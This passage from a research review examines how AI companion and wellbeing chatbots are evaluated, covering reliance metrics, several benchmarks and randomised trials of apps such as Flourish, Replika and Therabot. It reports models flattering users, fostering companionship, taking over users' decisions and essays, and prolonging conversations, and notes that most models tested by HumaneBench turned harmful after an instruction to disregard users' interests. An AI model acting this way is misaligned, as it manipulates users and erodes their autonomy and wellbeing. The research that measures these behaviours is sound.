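A person's state at the next session depends on their present state, the conversation and whatever else happens to them in between. A conversation can improve e while damaging c, which Wang and colleagues call the comfort trap. For example, someone who dreads a meeting with their manager might feel calmer after each evening's reassurance but become less able to face the meeting.

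Developers would have to estimate these capacities from questionnaires and behaviour. Self-determination theory's questionnaires could help measure autonomy and connection, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Four timescales

The proposal scores a system over four lengths of time:

| Timescale | What it scores |
|---|---|
| A reply | Whether it is understanding, well grounded, honest, clear about its limits and respectful of the person's choices |
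| A conversation | Change in the person's sense of agency and readiness to cope, from start to end |
| A long period | The four capacities, and how well the person does under stress |
| The ending | Distress when the service changes or closes, and whether the person finds other support |

The long-period score includes a correction for bad luck. Suppose a person's capacities score 60 out of 100 and they lose their job. If people who start at 60 and lose a job usually fall to 50, and this person falls only to 54, they have done 4 points better than expected. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 6. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show that the system caused the 4-point difference, because the person may have had a good severance package or a supportive partner.

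Few evaluations consider what happens when a person loses an AI companion. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people felt something like grief after such a loss, and reacted less strongly if they had been warned. Their formula subtracts points for distress and for repeated attempts to restore the old companion, and adds points if the person successfully moves to other support.

Most existing benchmarks are special cases of this scheme. A standard empathy test measures only the empathy in one reply, and a standard test of emotional support measures how much emotional intensity falls over one conversation.

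Wang and colleagues also prove that chatbots with equal scores on their replies and conversations can have different long-term results. In their example, two chatbots look identical in everything an evaluator observes during a session, but afterward one chatbot's users gain capacity and the other's lose it. The example is artificial, since identical conversations would presumably have the same effects. In practice, the conversations would differ in ways that the scores miss. One chatbot might calm people by helping them plan a phone call and another by telling them the call can wait, and both could reduce distress by two points.

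### The reliance ratio

To detect growing reliance, the proposal counts the moments when a person has to manage a difficult emotion and calculates the share that they take to the system:

reliance = moments taken to the system ÷ all difficult moments

If someone has ten such moments in a week, takes six to the system, handles three alone and takes one to a friend, the ratio is 6 ÷ (6 + 3 + 1) = 0.6.

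That number alone says nothing about harm. Consider two people with the same ratio, using invented figures:

| | Night-shift nurse | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decisions made autonomously | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Change in social connection over six months | +1 point | −6 points |
| Change in coping over six months | +3 points | −4 points |

The nurse uses the system after work, when her friends are asleep, and still sees them at weekends. The student has stopped phoning his sister. A reader can tell the nurse's sensible use from what looks like dependence in the student only by checking the other rows.

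The second row uses Wang and colleagues' test of autonomy, which covers decisions that involve a person's values. A decision counts as autonomous if the person freely asked for or accepted the guidance, their own goals shaped the guidance, and they assessed it before acting. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the decision's score is the product of the three. Someone who asks for advice about a job offer, explains what they want from work and then follows the answer without assessing it scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

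The ratio can also mislead by rising when a person uses the system less. If the person with ten difficult moments a week improves until they have only two, and takes both to the system, their ratio rises from 0.6 to 1.0 even though they now use it for two moments instead of six. The formula also gives each period equal weight, regardless of how many difficult moments it included. If a person has one difficult moment in the first week and takes it to the system, then has ten in the second week and takes two, their average ratio is (1.0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6. But they took only three of their eleven difficult moments to the system, or 27%.

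Wang and colleagues accept that the ratio measures exposure and has to be interpreted alongside the other measures. But their formal version sets a separate limit on it, as well as minimum values for autonomy and change in connection. A limit of 0.5 would rule out both the nurse's use and the student's. They suggest letting users adjust the limits, which would help the nurse, but the student could also raise his limit.

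Even the full set of measures would not show whether the system caused the changes they record. The student may have turned to the system because he had already fallen out with his sister. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who feel less connected later rely more on AI companions. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on users.

### Tests of a single reply

Because following people is slow, researchers mostly test the models' behaviour, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. *INTIMA*, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), tests how models respond to people who treat them as companions. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests whether models help people stay in charge of their own decisions. HumaneBench, by the group Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' wellbeing. Two benchmarks from 2026 use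 longer interactions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), simulates whole conversations, and *LifeSide*, by Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), simulates years of a person's life.

| Benchmark | What the model responds to | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | One message | 368 messages | 4, from 2025 or earlier |
| HumanAgencyBench | One message | 3,000 messages | 25, up to GPT-5 |
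| HumaneBench | Prompts under three sets of instructions | 800 prompts | 15, up to GPT-5.1 |
| ImpactBench | A six-turn conversation | 48,540 conversations | 10, from 2026 |
| LifeSide | Two to three years of conversations | 111,674 tasks | 9, plus added memory systems |

INTIMA's messages are based on 53 Reddit posts in which people described their bonds with a chatbot. In one message, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was always ready to listen and that the user deserved support from people around them. Anthropic's Claude also offered to help but emphasized human relationships more. Kaffee and colleagues label behaviors in the replies that reinforce companionship, such as flattery or claims to have feelings, and behaviors that maintain boundaries, such as directing the person to other people. All four models reinforced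 companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

The labels describe a reply, but whether the reply does any harm depends on who receives it. The original test relied on one AI judge, which labelled each reply once. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later applied the same labels to longer conversations, using a panel of three AI judges. All three gave different labels in only about 1.6% of cases, though AI judges that agree can still be making the same mistake.

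HumanAgencyBench starts each reply with ten points and deducts some for specified faults. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored 0. Average scores across the 25 models were low:

| Behaviour | Average score |
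|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

The most striking result is a drop in scores for social boundaries, which test whether a model turns down a request to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. A newer model can therefore score much lower on one of these measures, and the earlier scores show that the behaviour was technically achievable. Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat high scores as always better, and accept that some people would consider it appropriate for a model built as a companion to agree to be one.

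Human judgement offers only a rough check on these scores, because people agreed weakly with one another. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58.

HumaneBench tests how easily instructions can change a model's behaviour. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. ForkLog, a news site, reported that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but ten began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained protective. Companies write hidden instructions for the models in their products, so a model's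 good score does not guarantee that a companion app built on it will behave well.

### Tests of a whole conversation

Testing one reply at a time also misses behaviour that appears under pressure. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model gave a balanced view of a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when pressed for an answer. In another, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. Both opening replies would probably have scored well on their own.

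MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports how ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved in conversations with AI-simulated teenagers and adults. Each test gives the simulated user a goal and a hidden aim, such as getting the model to take over a decision, and an AI judge checks the conversation for one good or bad behaviour. The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad one in 53.1%. They did worst in learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In emotional conversations, they often encouraged healthy coping, but they invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7% of tests.

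The simulated users are designed to provoke these behaviours, so the percentages don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use. Some of the behaviours are also debatable. For example, asking "Would you like to talk about it?" invites further conversation, but a good friend would ask it too. The majority view of outside experts matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts agreed poorly with each other on some behaviours.

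More fundamentally, a simulated user has no life outside the conversation. Its messages can become calmer, but it can't phone a friend the next day, discover that it has forgotten how to write an essay, or regret leaving a job. If researchers programmed it to report such effects, the results would reflect their assumptions, as in the loneliness simulation described earlier. MIT Media Lab accepts that passing a test of whether an AI supports users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous.

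### A simulated life

LifeSide comes closest to testing a long relationship. Wu and colleagues created 2,000 fictional people, each with a personality, goals, relationships and two to three years of events. Each person has had about 57 sessions with a chatbot and often said less than they thought. The tested model has to recall events, infer what the person is like, protect their secrets and offer support. An AI judge that can read the person's hidden thoughts scores the support from 0 to 5 on each of six scales.

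No system's average across the six scales reached 37% of the maximum. From Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, however, Wu and colleagues tested only smaller, cheaper models. They also tried adding memory systems, which supply a few relevant records instead of the whole history. The results for GPT-5-mini with one such system, Mem0, were mixed:

| Scale | GPT-5-mini with full history | With Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
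| Empathy | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Recalling the causes of distress | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Fitting support to the person | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Helping to regulate emotion | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Supporting autonomy | 2.02 | 2.26 |
| Collaboration | 2.02 | 2.26 |

With Mem0, the model was better at identifying why the person was upset, but its score for helping them calm down and cope fell by 38%. Like ENPMR-Bench, LifeSide suggests that finding a relevant memory and using it well are different skills. The six scores add up to almost the same total in both columns, 10.19 and 10.24, so a single average would not show the fall.

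*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a rule against this kind of averaging. AI would be judged by its effects on several parts of life, including health, relationships and finances, and a gain in one part could not make up for an unacceptable loss in another. Under this rule, a companion that raised its users' mood could still fail because they saw less of their families. The researchers have not tested the idea in a trial, and someone would have to decide how large a loss is unacceptable.

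Although LifeSide spans two or three years, it does not measure how a companion affects someone over that time. Wu and colleagues wrote the life events and past conversations before the tested model joined the conversation, so its replies cannot change them, and the person cannot grow dependent on the model or outgrow it. Two of the scales also have names similar to Wang and colleagues' capacities but measure different things. "Autonomy" measures whether the model leaves the person free to choose what to disclose, and "regulation" measures how helpful the support was rather than whether the person can manage without it.

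### Near-term value and long-term risk

Training has the same short horizon as most of these tests. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use that title phrase for the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, divide wellbeing into four facets and set the immediate value of AI in each against a possible long-term cost:

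| Facet | Near-term value | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, help with unfamiliar skills | Weaker critical thinking, recall and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, advice, practice for difficult conversations | Less tolerance of friction with people, withdrawal |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour, less distress | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore who one is, greater confidence | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose at work |

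People can report everything in the middle column straight after a conversation, so training on their ratings rewards it. The effects in the right-hand column take longer to appear, and the person may never connect them with the AI. Someone who has lost the habit of checking their own reasoning may not notice, and could keep rating each answer highly.

The table compares near-term benefits with long-term risks and leaves out long-term benefits, which makes AI look worse than the paper's own discussion does. Denton and colleagues mention that carefully designed tutoring can help people develop over time, and that rehearsing a hard conversation can make someone more confident in the real one. The evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. A year-long study of cancer specialists found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, but the effects on whole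 societies, such as weaker norms of give and take, are mostly speculation. A fair evaluation would measure long-term improvement as well as decline.

A longer-term measure can still fail to show whether a person is better off. Denton and colleagues write that developers of recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, realised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and began to optimise for "long-term value". But the developers usually measured this by whether people kept coming back, which can reward the same habits as clicks.

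### Following real people

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for wellbeing, recommends asking willing users how they are days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could use established questionnaires, such as the PERMA-Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and add questions about the decision or habit discussed. For example, a month after someone asks whether to leave a job, researchers could ask whether they regret what they did. The paper also recommends that developers repeat the same tests after each model update, which is a sensible precaution given how far the Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell.

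Wang and colleagues would also measure how people are doing during periods without the system. If someone copes well only on days when they can consult it, the system is supporting them but has not made them more capable. For some people, such as those with a permanent disability, that support may be all they want. Ding and colleagues likewise judge success by what a person can understand, decide, do and sustain over time.

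Studies that follow people over time are difficult to run and interpret. People who are unhappy with a system tend to leave, so the remaining users can look better off even if it helped nobody. Denton and colleagues point out that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run at the scale of a popular chatbot, and that jobs, families and other events also affect people's well-being. Random assignment accounts for these other influences, but the developer may still have replaced the model by the time results arrive.

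Better measurement also requires more information about people. If someone brings six of ten difficult moments to a system, its logs contain only those six. To calculate the reliance ratio, the system's maker must also learn about the three they handled alone and the one they took to a friend, which they may have had good reason to keep private. Wang and colleagues therefore want explicit consent, as little data collection as possible, and user control over follow-up. People who decline will be missing from the results, and they may be the ones who most value managing without the system.

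## Trials of whether these systems improve wellbeing

Randomised trials assign people by chance to use a system or do something else. The groups should therefore start out alike, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the system caused it. The studies of GROW, the student coach, and of Quan and colleagues' emotional support agent had no such comparison.

No randomised trial found so far has tested a complete needs-based agent. The closest trials tested a wellbeing app, general chatbots, a companion app and therapy chatbots. These systems have some parts of the loop, usually conversation and sometimes memory, but none is known to predict how a particular person would respond to different actions. Several of the trials used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and newer models might do better or worse.

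### A wellbeing app for students

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the system most like a needs-based agent, a phone app called Flourish. Each session starts with a quick check-in on the user's mood. A chatbot named Sunnie, which ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then talks with the user and suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. The app remembers earlier conversations, fits its suggestions to the user's mood, situation and past activity, and summarizes their moods each week. It therefore observes, remembers and acts, but the paper does not describe any forecast of what an activity would do for a particular student.

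In autumn 2024, researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to either the app or a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week for six weeks.

By the end, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive affect, measured with the Subcomponents of Affect Scale. The average student with the app scored higher than about 63% of those without it. Students with the app became calmer but no more vigorous. Loneliness, measured with a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, fell in both groups over the term, but faster with the app. Belonging on campus, measured with a single question, and resilience, measured with the Brief Resilience Scale, improved in the app group and changed little in the other. Scores for mindfulness and for flourishing, which covers meaning, relationships and self-acceptance, stayed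 level in the app group and fell in the other. The app made no detectable difference to negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress.

These effects are small and statistically fragile. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the app did nothing, and researchers usually accept results below 0.05. Six of the eight main outcomes met that threshold, with p-values for the trend over time between 0.020 and 0.047. A strict correction for testing eight outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of these trends reaches. However, that correction is harsh when outcomes overlap as much as these do, and seven of the eight favoured the app. The evidence for the week-six difference in positive affect is also stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. The app probably had some effect, but the results for belonging and resilience need to be replicated before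 anyone relies on them.

Only 43% of the app group used the app on two days a week throughout. Cachia and colleagues kept the others in the analysis, which is the right way to judge what happens when a college hands out an app, though it may understate the effect on regular users. They report average use of 3.49 days a week and take this as a sign of the app's appeal, but their fortnightly figures work out at only 2.3 to 2.9 days a week. The app also rewards use with badges and a streak counter, so frequent use is weak evidence that students found it valuable. The trial can't show whether these rewards improved wellbeing.

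Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### What knowing the user adds

Flourish combined activities with memory and tailoring, so any benefit to students may have come from the activities alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested what personal information adds to an otherwise similar chatbot. They work at Google DeepMind, and Google has been adding personalisation to its assistant, Gemini.

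Over five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a chatbot, on topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from day to day. Another group's received a summary of the earlier conversations. The third group's received a profile based on a long survey of the person's personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it changed little else:

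| Outcome | Memory, compared with neither | Survey profile, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Personal details shared, by count | +0.30 | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48 | +0.28 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
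| Belief in one's own effectiveness | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Each figure is in points or items on that measure's own scale. The rows on suggestions come from a task in which the AI proposed new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance by whether participants accepted the impossible uses, and neither kind of personalisation increased it. Only the 0.48 figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that was not corrected for multiple tests.

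Repeated sessions affected closeness more than personalisation did. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, so a designer who saw this rise in a product with memory might wrongly credit the memory.

The number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.16 per session in the group without personalisation and by 0.25 in the group with memory, yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This finding was also exploratory. If it is replicated, users could be telling agents with memory more about themselves than they realise.

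The two kinds of personalisation also differed in how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. After five days, the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Relative to comfort with chatbots, the survey profile raised comfort with experts by 0.30 points and with friends by a borderline 0.25. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so replaces a human adviser less easily. Because every group talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show that AI caused the drop, and five days of thinking about difficult relationships could have put people off asking others.

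On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a survey-based profile. The memory version had nothing to remember on day one, which makes it less likely that people found the advice presumptuous because the chatbot already seemed to know them. As Akbulut and colleagues note, both versions had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the wording of those instructions, rather than knowledge of the user, may have caused the difference.

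The trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Its chatbot was told to use what people had stated and not to speculate further, whereas a needs-based agent depends on inference. The trial also reported no measure of wellbeing. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots did measure social and emotional health, with memory switched on and off. Memory had no detectable effect on it, according to Akbulut and colleagues.

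A trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers slightly more support for personalisation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve…*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the rest talked to it about their hobbies. In half of the advice groups, the model received the person's demographic details, their answers to questions about the problem and their responses to questionnaires covering mood and wellbeing. It therefore had something like a state estimate, although people had supplied it themselves.

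Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people with the personalised adviser said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose adviser knew nothing about them. The personalised group also scored slightly higher on wellbeing, by 0.05 points (plausible range 0.01 to 0.08). Luettgau and colleagues derived this score from several questionnaires, including the WHO-5 wellbeing index and short screens for depression and anxiety.

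The extra advice-following can explain only a small part of that gain. People who followed advice improved by 0.11 points more than those who did not. Even if following the advice caused that whole difference, four more followers in every hundred people would raise the group's average by less than 0.005 points. The rest of the gain may have come from the adviser's replies suiting people better, or leaving them less unsettled by discussing a problem.

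Luettgau and colleagues favour the idea that personal information reduced a negative effect of the conversation. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed a hobby, such as gardening or football. Personalised advice was better for wellbeing than unpersonalised advice, but at follow-up the people who had received it did not differ from the hobby group.

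The advice still influenced what people did. Across all the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed it, and the figure stayed above 60% for serious problems and high-stakes suggestions. Nobody checked what people had done, so some of these reports may reflect politeness or faulty memory. As a baseline, 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. The screens for depression and anxiety showed no extra harm either. About 6% to 8% of each group got noticeably worse, whatever they had discussed, although a filter had removed the few harmful replies before anyone saw them.

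### Ordinary chatbot use and companionship

A single conversation is a weak test of systems that people may use every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

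On average, about 47% of the text chatbot's messages contained an empathetic response, compared with 43% for the engaging voice version and 29% for the neutral voice version. Despite this large difference in warmth, users' outcomes did not detectably differ. Developers should therefore be cautious about using empathy scores for a chatbot's replies to predict whether it will benefit users.

People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so heavier use may have caused the worse outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by capping some people's daily minutes.

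Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the fall in average loneliness over the four weeks is not evidence of benefit. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the research as a collaboration between the company, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab. The main result was unfavorable to heavy use.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a comparison group that used no AI. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a good comparison because both groups typed alone on a device, used an app with game-like rewards and had the same surveys and interviews. A difference between the groups would therefore have more to do with companionship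 than with having a daily routine.

Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale or on a social health questionnaire, which asks about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit or harm from Replika, but the trial could have missed an effect as large as the biggest gain in the Flourish trial, which was 0.33 standard deviations.

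The groups did differ on one measure, which was how much people said they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On days 7 and 14, people using Replika averaged about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 in the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21. The greater wish for contact casts some doubt on both the worry that a companion satisfies people just enough to stop them looking for friends and the hope that it meets the need for relatedness. The measure can't show whether Replika encouraged people to seek company or merely reminded them that they lacked it.

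Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (the correlation was 0.71 by day 21). But seeing Replika as humanlike was unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or these people overestimated how much the app had helped them. A company that asked users only whether the app had helped their relationships would get favorable answers from its most attached users, even if their social health had not improved.

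### Patients and people in distress

Therapy chatbots have produced larger effects, but their trials enrol people with symptoms, who have more room to improve. The results do not carry over to healthy users, and reducing symptoms is a narrower outcome than improving wellbeing.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot, which prompted them daily, while the others were put on a waiting list. Dartmouth, which developed Therabot, reports in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used it. That figure compares them with their own starting scores, not with the people on the waiting list.

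A trial of the app Wysa shows why a comparison group matters. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial with patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points over 12 weeks with Wysa and by 2.59 points without it. Anyone who had measured only the Wysa group might have credited the app with the whole change. The trial was too small to settle whether Wysa works, because researchers lost touch with 30 of the 76 patients.

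The strongest comparison is *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 977 university students to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks and followed them up three months later. Anxiety fell more in the AI group than in either of the others, and wellbeing and life satisfaction rose more, both at the end of the programme and at follow-up. The AI group also did better than the waiting list on depression.

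Beating group therapy is much stronger evidence than beating a waiting list, because people in group therapy also get attention and have reason to expect help. The AI could still have done better without being a better therapist, because students can open an app at any time but must attend a group at a fixed time, and some people dislike discussing their anxiety in front of others. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), which appears to cover the same trial, adds that students who felt a stronger working bond with the AI used it more, and that this was indirectly linked to improvement. The bond could have helped them, or they could have bonded with the AI because it was already helping.

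Designing a chatbot specifically for therapy may add little benefit over a general chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app built around a goal-focused form of therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Over three weeks, both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with questionnaires alone, but neither significantly improved anxiety or wellbeing. ChatMind did slightly better than ChatGPT, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With only 147 participants across three groups, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for ChatMind.

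### The trials side by side

The last column lists the parts of the needs-based loop that each trial's system is known to have had, besides conversation.

| Trial | System | People | Length | Compared with | Result | Parts of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | 486 students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Small gains in positive affect, belonging and resilience; none in negative affect, depression or anxiety | Mood check-in, memory, tailored activities |
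| Akbulut and colleagues | Relationship adviser | 992 people | 5 days | Same adviser without personal information | No clear effect on closeness or over-reliance; no wellbeing measure | Memory or a profile |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o as adviser | 2,302 UK residents | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Chat about hobbies | No lasting difference in wellbeing | A profile, for half the advice groups |
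| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 981 people | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use | None tested |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | 183 people | 21 days | Word games | No effect on loneliness or social health | None tested |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms | 4 weeks of daily prompts | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms | Daily prompts |
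| Shoshani and colleagues | Conversational AI | 977 students | 12 weeks, follow-up after 3 months | Group therapy, waiting list | Less anxiety and higher wellbeing than both | None tested |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind | 147 adults | 3 weeks | ChatGPT, questionnaires only | Less depression than questionnaires only; no clear advantage over ChatGPT | Goal-focused conversation |

The systems showed the largest benefits when the comparison group was on a waiting list or filled in questionnaires. Most of the advantage disappeared when the comparison group played word games, chatted about hobbies or used another chatbot, except in Shoshani and colleagues' study.

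### What a waiting list cannot rule out

A waiting-list control group shows how people would have fared without the intervention. In the Flourish trial, the passing of the term, new friendships and approaching exams affected both groups, so comparing the groups accounted for these influences. The comparison can't separate the effect of the app from the effects of everything else that came with being in the app group.

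Students' expectations may have affected the results. Cachia and colleagues told students that they would be using a "science-based well-being app", and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. Others may give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers cannot hide from students whether they have the app, whereas in a drug trial they can hide who has the real pill. The students on the waiting list knew that they had missed out, and some may have put off doing anything about their wellbeing.

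Students using Flourish did not report less anxiety or sadness, as they might have if they had simply been answering to please. This is only partial evidence against that bias, because an app that presents itself as building strengths may raise expectations about calm and belonging in particular.

Stopping twice a week to think about their mood could also explain the students' results, as could writing down three good things or going for a walk, which some of them did. People did these exercises long before chatbots, with a notebook or a book of instructions. A comparison group that received the same exercises on paper would show whether Sunnie added anything.

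*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something as minimal as basic educational material. Any measured benefit may then arise only because the chatbot is more interesting. Pooling the trials does not solve this problem if a review mixes weak comparisons with strong ones. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier reviews in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, and set out to analyse trials by the strength of their comparison groups.

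An active comparison may also help people, which makes it harder to interpret a finding of no difference. Luettgau and colleagues found advice no better than a chat about hobbies, but they had no group without a conversation, so they couldn't tell whether both helped or neither did. Wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, but it might have declined in people who had no conversation. The safest design includes both an active comparison and a group that receives nothing, as in the trials by Shoshani and colleagues and by Kuta and colleagues.

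### Isolating the needs model

Even a perfect comparison group would show only that a whole product works. A developer deciding whether to build a needs model has to know what that part adds. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting* shows how a trial can find out. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), researchers randomly gave 543 people one of five versions of a goal-setting chatbot:

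1. Two fixed questions, much like a form.
2. Scripted guidance, step by step.
3. The same guidance, with suggestions from a language model.
4. The same guidance, with personal feedback from a language model.
5. Guidance, suggestions and feedback together.

Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows what suggestions add, and comparing versions 2 and 4 shows what feedback adds. Version 5 shows whether suggestions and feedback work better together.

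No trial found so far varies how a system uses a model of a person's needs to choose its actions and then measures wellbeing over weeks. The Swiss experiment on support prompts came close, because it randomly varied whether a distress score or a stated need triggered each message, but it sent prepared prompts and tracked their effects only briefly. Luettgau and colleagues varied what information the model had about a person, but not how it used that information to choose an action.

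The effect of estimating users' needs is hard to isolate, partly because a language model has no separate component for this that researchers can remove. If they take out the written estimate of the user's state, the model can still guess from the conversation that someone is lonely and reply accordingly. The comparison group would then receive a weaker form of needs estimation, and the trial would understate its effect.

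A better test would give one group an agent that acts on an estimate of each person's own needs, and another group an agent that acts on an estimate taken from a different participant. The agents would otherwise be identical, with the same memory, choice of actions and number of messages. Both would seem equally attentive, so if the first group did better, accuracy would be the likely reason. This is worth checking because Quan and colleagues found that feeling understood was almost unrelated to how accurate the estimates were. A third group, whose agent had no explicit estimate, would show whether a wrong estimate does harm.

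Such a trial would have to be large. If an accurate needs model improved wellbeing by a tenth of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of final scores would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Measuring everyone's wellbeing at the start as well would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to limit the agent to mild actions, such as suggesting a walk or a call to a friend, because deliberately misreading someone in serious distress would be indefensible. The trial therefore couldn't test the needs model on people in serious distress, for whom an accurate estimate matters most.

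## How dependence develops

Dependence on an AI agent is reliance that persists or grows after it stops benefiting the person, or that weakens their own abilities or their relationships with other people. A person can therefore use an agent every day for years without being dependent on it. Researchers can detect dependence only by following people over time. The best evidence comes from a month-long trial of a modified language model and from surveys of people who use companion apps and general chatbots. None of these systems is a complete needs-based agent, but like one, they hold personal conversations and sometimes have memory.

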